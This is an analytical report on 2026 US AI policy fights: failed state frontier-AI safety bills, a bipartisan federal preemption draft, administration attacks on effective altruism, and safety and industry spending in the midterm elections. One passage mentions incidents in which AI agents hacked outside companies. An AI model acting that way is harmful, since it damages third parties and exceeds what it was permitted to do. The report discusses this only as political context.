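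| End | Postponed indefinitely, 17 April | Filed among failed bills, 6 March | Stalled in a Senate committee |

The two sums come from the Washington Examiner, which cites public records. The legislatures' own records support its account of when the bills appeared.

### Utah's HB 286 and the White House memo

HB 286 applied mainly to companies that developed the most advanced models and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. It would have required them to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted weapons attacks, and separate plans for protecting children if minors were likely to use their chatbots. They would also have had to summarise their risk assessments before releasing a new model, and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger was imminent. Fines could have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones,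 according to a summary from the Better Utah Institute. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers, and much of it resembled California's SB 53.

Fiefia, who used to work for Google, presented the bill mainly as a way to protect children. He told Deseret News (2026) that "we can't lose our children" to innovation and that competition had made companies treat safety as an afterthought. A House committee voted 8–0 in favour of the bill on 27 January, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

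On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the legislation "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" without further explanation. The bill reached debate on the House floor, but days after the memo the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" it, which put it on hold. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that it never received a final vote.

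Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo had caused enough confusion to doom the bill, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). But three weeks before the memo, Cullimore had already told Deseret News that Utah should regulate AI development with a "super light touch" and that HB 286 could conflict with Trump's December executive order against state AI laws. He thought the bill needed work but did not consider it dead. The memo therefore probably strengthened existing doubts among Utah's Republican leaders and made a compromise harder.

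The executive order had made an exception for child safety, so the Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* accused the White House of breaking a promise. But HB 286 also covered catastrophic risks. NetChoice, a technology industry group, later argued that the exception did not apply to the similar public safety plans in Tennessee's bill. The White House may have read the order the same way, but it did not say so.

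Other Republicans objected to the pressure on Utah. Governor Spencer Cox said states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). About 50 Republican state lawmakers signed a letter defending laws to reduce "risks at leading AI labs" as well as to protect young people, as quoted in Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). But the speaker of the Florida House said he agreed with the White House and would not bring up an AI bill backed by the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis.

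### The bills in Nebraska and Tennessee

Nebraska's LB 1083, introduced by Senator Tanya Storer, also covered both catastrophic risks and child safety. Developers could have met its requirements by following federal standards, but only if the state's attorney general found those standards at least as strict. At a hearing on 9 February, Doris testified for the bill, as did representatives of the attorney general, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference, and nobody testified against it.

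The committee then voted 7–0 for an amendment that replaced the bill's entire text, removing its rules on catastrophic risk. The Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) shows that the new text came from another senator's chatbot bill, which would have banned "human-like" features for minors and required companies to put users' wellbeing ahead of profit. The legislature postponed the new version indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Three days earlier, the governor had approved a different chatbot safety law as part of the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which also dealt with farmers' data.

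The Tennessee bill got further. Doris told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and the sponsors had incorporated its feedback, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*. The amended bill covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue and chatbots with at least a million monthly users. It also defined catastrophic risk more narrowly and let companies publish summaries of their safety practices. StateScoop could not establish which of these changes the White House had requested.

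On 15 April the state Senate sent its version back to committee. The House passed the bill 94–0 the next day, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but representatives could by then vote for it knowing that it had stalled in the Senate. In June TACIR, a state commission, confirmed in its *Research Plan* (2026) for a study of AI and child safety that the bill had not passed. The plan also notes that Tennessee had banned chatbots that pose as mental health professionals.

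If Doris was right that the sponsors had accommodated the White House's objections, the failure in Tennessee suggests that White House opposition was not the only obstacle. Legislators in both Nebraska and Tennessee passed narrower rules for chatbots but did not require safety plans for advanced models. Concern for children had helped the groups find Republican sponsors and religious allies, but it was not enough to pass the parts of the bills about catastrophic risk.

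### Who was behind the bills

The Washington Examiner presented the campaigns as the work of outside groups with ties to the left. It pointed to Omidyar's and the Heisings' money, Beckstead's years at Open Philanthropy and the number of Encode staff who had worked for Democrats or progressive groups. It also reported that Revanur's LinkedIn page no longer listed an internship with Cori Bush, a left-wing Democratic congresswoman, and that Encode's website no longer carried posts criticising the federal immigration enforcement agency. The article gives no date or reason for either deletion, though Encode may have wanted to look less partisan.

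To explain why conservatives should care, the newspaper quoted Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that studies nonprofits. Watson wrote in 2021, before these bills existed, that scepticism is warranted when "nominal conservatives start rushing to the left" as left-wing money arrives.

A spokesman for the Secure AI Project replied that public support for AI safeguards probably explained "much of the inbound interest we have from elected officials", implying that legislators often approached the group. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, said that Encode worked with both parties and had supported Cruz and the Trump administration on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sexual deepfakes. He also said that in Utah Encode had worked with policymakers and bereaved parents to "help craft smart policy", so its role there went beyond endorsing a finished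 bill.

The records show that the two groups coordinated. They shared a law firm in Nebraska and jointly paid for a poll in Utah, and the bills resemble one another and SB 53 closely enough to suggest a common model. The groups were also active in each state before its bill appeared.

That order of events does not show who approached whom, because a group that a legislator had invited to help would also hire lobbyists before the bill was introduced. Encode's gift does not show that it bought Fiefia's support, either. He had already passed an online privacy law and was known for taking on technology companies, and donors often give to politicians who agree with them. Still, critics had reason to be suspicious of a $10,000 gift made five days before the launch. Correspondence between the groups and the sponsors, or the dates when the sponsors first requested a draft, would be better evidence.

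The evidence that voters agreed with the groups comes largely from the groups' own polls. In a Utah poll, 90% of voters supported requiring developers to adopt "safety and security protocols to manage critical risks and protect children", according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*. A Tennessee poll that used the same words found 88% support, according to the Upper Cumberland Business Journal's *Series of lawsuits has alleged that AI chatbots contributed to the deaths*. This wording is easy to support because it mentions protecting children but not any costs. The Secure AI Project also said that 91% of Utah's Republicans and 91% of its Democrats backed HB 286.

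A poll by the Sutherland Institute (2026), a Utah think tank, was more mixed. It found broad support for regulating AI, but voters put more responsibility for children's safety on parents, technology companies and schools than on government. Many voters probably wanted some safeguards, but the polls give little indication of how they would have weighed this bill against the objections to it. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, for example, told Deseret News that Fiefia was legislating from "speculative fears" and the experiences of a few unrepresentative users.

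The donors' politics also do not reliably indicate who supported the bills. Fifteen of the Tennessee bill's 16 sponsors were Republicans, and Nebraska's Catholic and family groups had their own reasons to want limits on chatbots.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50", so people's protection should not depend on where they live.

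The draft would require developers of advanced models to disclose their safety practices and report critical incidents. It would also protect whistleblowers and set rules for independent organisations to verify safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In exchange, it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The 2025 moratorium was longer and included no national safety rules.

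Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the draft. The group's president, Brad Carson, said that it would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms while Congress stalled. Earlier that week, before the draft's public release, the group had begun advertising in Massachusetts to urge Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but he did not think its protections were strong enough to justify preemption.

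Nebraska's LB 1083 would have accepted federal standards at least as strict as its own, while leaving the state free to require more. The draft's preemption clause would remove that freedom for three years, even if new dangers appeared.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thought the safety groups had made a mistake. In *The Flood* in July, he described the draft as a stronger and more enforceable federal version of the most ambitious state laws, with more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He accepted that preemption was a real drawback, but wrote that the groups had treated it as disqualifying and ignored the gains. He said the advertisements against Trahan did not discuss the draft's safety provisions, and that one showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.

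Leicht inferred two tactical reasons for the groups' opposition. First, they expected state laws and growing public concern to bring a better offer later. Second, they depended on the coalition that had defeated the moratorium, and most of its members, such as child safety groups, unions and populists, would never trade state laws for rules on catastrophic risk. He considered both reasonable in themselves.

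The history of the federal proposals gives some support to waiting. A year after the moratorium failed, Congress had a draft that offered real safety rules in exchange for a shorter ban. Illinois legislators had also just passed a bill on advanced models. But the defeats in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee suggest that the groups could not count on Republican states to increase the pressure on Congress.

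The coalition creates a harder problem for this strategy, because if its members reject any preemption, the safety groups cannot accept a better offer without losing the allies who helped them win it. Leicht also worried that politicians who cared about advanced AI but disagreed with the groups on other issues would conclude that compromise would only bring attack ads. He wanted donors to fund a wider range of safety groups, including some that could back a deal like Trahan's.

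Leicht admitted that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry and labour groups also opposed it, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements for companies. The safety groups may have deterred some co-sponsors, but nobody has identified any.

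Obernolte and Trahan had published the draft to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It was still a discussion draft in July, and there is no sign that they have introduced it since. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

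## Federal officials attack effective altruism by name, autumn 2026

The Great American AI Act was still a draft in September 2026, when an Anthropic employee's resignation brought AI risk to a much larger audience. Within about a week, federal officials were publicly naming effective altruism as the ideology behind calls to slow AI down.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. His posts had 173 million views by late September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an article for the newsletter Model Republic. Press accounts presented him as a programmer who had become convinced that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival and had resigned two months before his equity vested.

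The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disputed part of that story. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepted that Coxon's fears were sincere but argued that Coxon had belonged to an organised network of people with the same fears before he joined OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that the network helped him time and publicise his exit. If Goertzel is right, this weakens the story of a sudden awakening, but the argument about risk does not depend on when Coxon came to believe it.

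In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had called for ways of "pacing" the most advanced AI development. Amodei then published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for a slowdown. Curi and Caputo connected these calls to a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. Many members of Congress began to ask for regulation.

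### The administration's response

President Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the idea was a hoax. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, wrote that Trump had recast the debate in starkly personal terms.

At about the same time, the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House's account shared the post. Emil Michael, the department's undersecretary for research and engineering, then told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a wider effort to cast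 effective altruists as the enemy.

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires linked to effective altruism of spending $1 billion to turn Americans against AI, Roytburg reported. Sacks repeated the accusation in September 2026, by which time officials were making a similar attack from government accounts.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military into submission. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quoted him alongside the September statements, but his words appear to come from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year. The administration had designated the company a supply chain risk. In March a federal judge halted the designation and called the Pentagon's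 conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare* (Albergotti, 2026). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic therefore predated Coxon's resignation and was separate from the influence of safety donors.

Officials said they objected because a slowdown would let China take the lead in AI. Forlini added that a slowdown could also hurt a stock market that AI companies had lifted, and interpreted the attacks as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The movement was a convenient target because 70% of members surveyed in 2024 leaned left, 75% were white and nearly 69% were men, and some members had advocated open borders.

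### The memo about Amodei

In the week of 21 September, a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work at the White House, though some later accounts called it a White House memo.

The adviser described a movement that put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The memo also covered abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried. Its author named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and called their family and professional ties "the Anthropic knot". The author did not directly connect Dario Amodei to the more inflammatory subjects.

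Critics outside the administration also attacked the movement. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued from the left that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. At the end of October, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, returned to Sacks's theme with *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleged a "premeditated effort" by political committees, charities and research groups to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

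### Model Republic's analysis of the backlash

Johnston asked whether the criticism was itself a coordinated campaign. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR (a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models), and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

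All of these arguments had circulated before, but mentions of each spiked right after Coxon resigned. Johnston thought Amodei's essay probably explained the attention to METR.

He concluded that an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House and the AI industry had produced or amplified much of the criticism. One was Innovation Council Action, the advocacy group that Jordan Schachtel advised. Johnston described it as affiliated with the industry and linked to the *All-In* podcast, which also had ties to the White House. The others included Leading the Future, a political group; Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this advocacy; and Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors.

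This is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest in avoiding regulation took part in the campaign, but weaker evidence that they directed it. Johnston chose accounts because they were already spreading the criticism, so his sample cannot be used to estimate what share of all critics had links to the industry. A sudden rise in posts could also come from many people reacting separately to the same news, especially since it had reached more than 100 million people. Instructions, payments or shared drafts would be stronger evidence of coordination than timing.

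Johnston also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few, including Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed fears about AI as industry hype. Innovation Council Action was therefore one participant in a broader backlash. Johnston accepted that the many well-funded groups warning about AI deserved scepticism too, but said that the accusation of a concerted campaign applied equally to their accusers.

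### How the targets answered

The movement's organisations defended it openly. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, in an article published by eNCA, that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them and that it could explain them better. He also said that AI safety currently received the most emphasis, but that global health and development had for many years received much more money. This fairly corrected critics who treated the movement as an AI lobby, although the balance may be changing as Coefficient Giving spends more on AI.

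Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, told AFP it was good that the movement had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, answered the Pentagon's post in October. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), he pointed to $1.4 billion that GiveWell had directed to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives.

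Many other supporters stayed quiet. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026), a former diplomat who supports the movement's ideas, wrote that much of the movement "isn't speaking up" while the administration singled it out. Olvera said that many members, including some who work on AI safety, did not believe AI would kill everyone. If these members say nothing, the public hears mainly from the most alarmed members and from the movement's opponents.

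Curi and Caputo reported that Anthropic had been working to separate itself from effective altruism, but the remarks they quoted from Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell came from 2025, long before the memo. Dario Amodei promoted AI's benefits on X, but he remained a target for his warnings about pacing development, whether or not he accepted the effective altruist label.

Coefficient Giving's position before the attacks is clearer than its position after them. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave Smith an interview that was last updated on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Berger said that early grants for AI safety now looked "quite prescient". He accepted that "being weird is a cost", but thought philanthropy should support causes that most voters would not choose if there were strong ethical arguments for them. He also pointed out that many of his staff came from outside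 effective altruism, and rejected the idea that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation".

Coefficient had answered Sacks's original charge in 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. Its spokesperson told Roytburg about the benefits of technology and the organisation's support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks. The spokesperson addressed the claim that its donors were against technology but did not mention their connection to effective altruism.

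It is unclear how much METR and other leading grantees responded to the September campaign. The Center for AI Safety had already said in the spring, during the dispute over Humans First, that AI safety would be better off with less influence from effective altruism. In November it criticized Anthropic.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the center published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers mainly complained that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They also cited the company's February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to unilaterally pause development, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

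The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Some were safety researchers, while others wanted AI to develop faster. The center had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to its newsletter, *AISN #86*.

A company can consistently want all developers to slow down together and refuse to stop while its competitors continue, so the first complaint does not by itself prove hypocrisy. The removal of the commitments that Anthropic dropped matters more to the organisers' case because they were promises to act alone. Without them, outsiders have less assurance that the company would stop if its own tests revealed a serious danger.

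With the statement, safety advocates publicly broke with a company that Sacks and other critics often group with them. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of one network working for Anthropic's benefit. The center and Anthropic had both received money from Moskovitz, but organizations that share a donor can still seriously disagree.

The break may also have helped the center politically, since many Republicans distrusted Anthropic. But the organisers cited the company's conduct, and published the statement while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when criticism could influence investors. There is no direct evidence that they were responding to the attacks on effective altruism.

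The next day, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Williams doubted that effective altruists were independent enough to obstruct the industry, which Sacks had accused them of doing.

### Polls before and after the attacks

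Americans were worried about AI well before September 2026. Afterwards, a Politico poll reported by Forlini found that 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign. The available polls measured different things:

| Poll | Date | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
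| Pew | 2025 | More concern than excitement about AI in daily life | 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats |
| Blue Rose Research | September 2026 | How much attention the public gave to AI | Rose more in a week than in the past year |
| Politico | Reported 23 September 2026 | Belief in at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% |

The rise from about 50% to 63% does not establish a trend. Someone may worry about losing a job to AI without expecting human extinction, or see a moderate risk of extinction and still be excited about new medicines. A fair comparison would require asking similar samples the same question before and after the Pentagon's post.

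Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of the attacks, because Coxon's resignation, the hacking incidents and the warnings from AI companies' leaders all reached the public in the same few weeks, and Trump's denials added to the coverage. The attacks could have spread concern by drawing attention to it, or they could have limited the increase by persuading some people. An experiment that showed the Pentagon's post to a random half of respondents could distinguish between these possibilities.

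None of the three results measures attitudes to effective altruism. Singer cited The Economist for the finding that most people familiar with effective altruism's principles supported it. That is encouraging for the movement, but people who choose to learn its principles may already be sympathetic.

### Whether avoiding the label helped

Anthropic's leaders had declined the effective altruist label since at least 2023, but Trump's allies used Dario Amodei's past ties to the movement to make him its public face. Humans First had faced the same problem in the spring, when its origins made some of the president's allies suspicious even though its leader was pro-Trump, according to the Washington Examiner.

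Avoiding the name "effective altruism" did little to protect prominent organisations once opponents had a reason to look for connections to it. Smaller groups that escaped notice may have done better, but accounts of the backlash do not mention them.

Accepting the label did not prevent attacks either, but it left the Centre for Effective Altruism free to argue about the movement's ideas. When Anthropic's leaders answered, they also had to explain their past. A policy group with well-documented ties to the movement would probably gain more by briefly acknowledging them and returning to its proposal than by denying them.

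## Safety money in the 2026 midterm elections

In the autumn of 2026, while federal officials were attacking effective altruism, people who shared its concern about AI were spending tens of millions of dollars on the November congressional elections. Until then, most of the field's money had gone to charities, which cannot legally support candidates. The election money went through super PACs and advocacy nonprofits, and much of it came from new donors, including Anthropic and researchers at AI companies.

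### Leading the Future

Technology investors and executives launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025 with around $100 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The PAC supports light regulation and a single national AI law that would override state laws. Its main donors are Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. By spring 2026, the PAC and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

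Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, compares its method to that of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake built up a very large fund, then used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. In 2024 it took credit for unseating Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Such a fund can also influence candidates it never spends against, because they may keep quiet to avoid becoming a target.

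Several safety donors said this threat moved them to give. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi (2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*) that he did not want a repeat of crypto's influence in 2024. He gave to candidates of both parties who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave $500,000 and told the newsletter Transformer that Leading the Future "motivated me in particular" (*AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*). Neither man mentioned the attacks on effective altruism, so their donations appear to be a response to industry money rather than to that backlash.

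### Advocacy groups' shortage of money

Some supporters of AI safety also argued for looking beyond charities because research groups had more money than they could easily use, while advocacy nonprofits had very little. Private foundations can give to a 501(c)(4) only for nonpartisan work and must monitor how it spends the money, so most prefer charities. Individual donors don't face these restrictions.

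Donors who give to advocacy groups instead of charities lose a tax deduction. Under the rules that began in 2026, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves about $341,000 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor about as much as giving $659,000 to an advocacy group. The donor therefore has to decide whether $659,000 would do more good in advocacy than $1 million would in research.

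One advocate of this shift counted 158 grants that Coefficient Giving's AI fund made in 2025 and found only three for policy work, which went to RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and a policy fellowship run by Training for Good. The count was too low because the advocate searched for the word "policy" and so missed grants of more than $1 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, the Center for a New American Security and Global Shield. If all four came from the same fund, at least seven of the 158 grants, or 4%, were for policy work.

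The advocate accepted the correction but replied that these groups also appeared to be charities. The main argument therefore still holds. Coefficient funded a good deal of policy research, but the only notable grant to a 501(c)(4) that the advocate found was $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

There is little sign that donors cut their charity grants to pay for campaigns. Manifund expected the main AI safety funders to give $1.85 billion in 2026, and the $48 million in election money that Curi counted would be less than 3% of that.

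### Public First Action and its super PACs

The main safety network began a few months after Leading the Future. Its central group is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. Carson also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Public First Action sends money to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First PAC, which passes most of its money to the other two. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced the transfers through filings with the Federal Election Commission:

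| From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Jobs and Democracy | $15.4M |
| Public First Action | Defending Our Values | $7.9M |
| Public First Action | Public First PAC | $1M |
| Public First PAC | Jobs and Democracy | $4M |
| Public First PAC | Defending Our Values | $0.3M |

The nonprofit therefore put $24.3 million into super PACs. Adding the last two rows would count some of that money twice. The two party arms received $27.6 million from within the network, and 70% of it went to the Democratic arm, although the group describes itself as bipartisan.

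Anthropic's leaders and the company itself gave separately:

- **February 2026:** Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action.
- **16 July 2026:** Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported Dario Amodei's personal gift to the network.
- **22 July 2026:** Reuters reported that Anthropic would give another $20 million, in a story that Sledge cites. This brought the company's total to the $40 million that Koltai reports.

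Anthropic barred Public First Action from using the first $20 million to "influence federal elections", Transformer reported. Sledge says the limit applied to all the company's gifts. If so, other donors must have supplied the whole $24.3 million. If the limit covered only the first gift, other donors supplied at least the $5.5 million that had reached the super PACs by spring, before the second gift. Some accounts call the super PACs "Anthropic-funded", which the records don't establish. But Anthropic's money could pay for staff, polling and issue campaigns, which left more of the other donors' money free for elections.

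### Donors the public cannot identify

The super PACs' filings name Public First Action but not the people who fund it. Transformer criticised this arrangement in the spring, pointing out that Public First Action listed accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue yet kept voters from learning who was paying for its advertisements. Leading the Future disclosed its own donors, but it also funded Build American AI, a nonprofit that did not disclose its donors.

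Public First Action said it generally did not comment on donors. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said it was raising the public's call for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". His answer was about the group's opponents and did not address the criticism. Cohen, who had given openly, defended the arrangement as "pretty standard", and it is legal and common in Washington.

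Transformer's criticism is more persuasive because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, shares the criticised group's concern about AI. The newsletter's coverage of Leading the Future warrants more caution. In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) made the broader complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI both belong to a small group using big money to buy political influence.

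The secrecy is also a particular problem for AI safety groups because David Sacks and others had accused them of hiding behind wealthy backers. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the field's established funders are among Public First Action's anonymous donors.

### Researchers and Guardrails Alliance

Most of the donors who can be named work on AI. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, Peter Lofgren, also of Anthropic, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research. Some gave money to help elect candidates who might regulate their employers. Curi noted that researchers' political aims sometimes differ from their employers'. The difference is clearer at OpenAI, whose president was funding the other side, than at Anthropic, where the company and its staff gave to the same network.

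Guardrails Alliance also drew on technology workers but had a different aim. By October it had raised $11.7 million through a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). Its donors also include the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute. It is unclear who funds the institute.

Public First wants both parties to support binding rules on advanced AI. Guardrails wants candidates to fear taking the AI industry's money. Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, urged Democrats to oppose the Trump administration on AI "boldly". She told Curi that the election would test whether candidates who took that money lost, and whether people saw the money as a central reason for their defeat. Some Democrats objected because Guardrails also opposed members of their own party, such as Representative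 Jimmy Gomez of California. They warned that its strategy could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

A newer group, Tomorrow Together, took a similar approach. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads it with Karthik Ganapathy. The group announced $4 million in spending in October.

### What the published totals count

Reports of the election put very different figures on AI money, mainly because they measured different things:

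| Figure | What it counts | Published or counted to |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180M (Campaign Legal Center) | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups, spent or not | 29 September |
| $48M (Curi) | Safety groups and individual donors, including the money Guardrails had raised | 14 October |
| $50.7M (Sledge) | Spending on primaries by Leading the Future's and Public First's networks | 29 October |
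| $79M (Stan) | AI super PACs on both sides, across 68 House and Senate seats | 5 November |
| $44.4M and $27.9M (Gage) | Independent expenditures by safety and populist super PACs, then by industry ones | 6 November |

An independent expenditure is money that a group spends, mostly on advertising, to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. The $44.4 million excludes researchers' direct donations to candidates and any money Guardrails raised but did not spend. Curi's $48 million total is larger, even though it stops three weeks earlier, because it includes both.

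The $79 million comes from White's tracker, and Gage's two figures, which total $72.3 million, come from Transformer's. The two trackers probably include different groups. Transformer's own figures do not match exactly either. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), also in Transformer, puts Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October, slightly more than Gage's later total for the industry. The post-election reports due on 3 December cover the last weeks of the campaign and may change all of these numbers.

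By Gage's figures, the safety side spent about 60% more than the industry. But the safety side's total includes spending by Guardrails and Tomorrow Together, which campaigned mainly against the industry's political power. Subtracting all $11.7 million that Guardrails had raised by October and the $4 million that Tomorrow Together announced leaves about $29 million, so the groups most concerned with catastrophic risk may have spent only about as much as the industry.

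### The New York primary

The two main networks spent more on Alex Bores than on any other candidate. Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan, or about $13 million based on Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks.

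Bores came second to Micah Lasher, so the safety side had spent roughly a third of its $44.4 million on one losing candidate. Leading the Future gained little from Bores's defeat, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The race showed other candidates that Leading the Future could help defeat them if they opposed it, but also that they could expect even more money in support.

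Both networks spent less after that. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after a revolt by OpenAI staff. According to Hashim and Irwin, Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

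### Results by party

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. They took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, as Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, and more than 40 House seats by Gage's later count. Gage lists these results for the AI groups:

| Group and role | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, backing Democrats | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | All won |
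| Public First, backing Republicans | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer, Pete Ricketts | Only Ricketts won |
| Leading the Future, in competitive races | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout (all Republicans) | All lost |
| Guardrails Alliance, opposing | Jon Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely, Jimmy Gomez | All lost |
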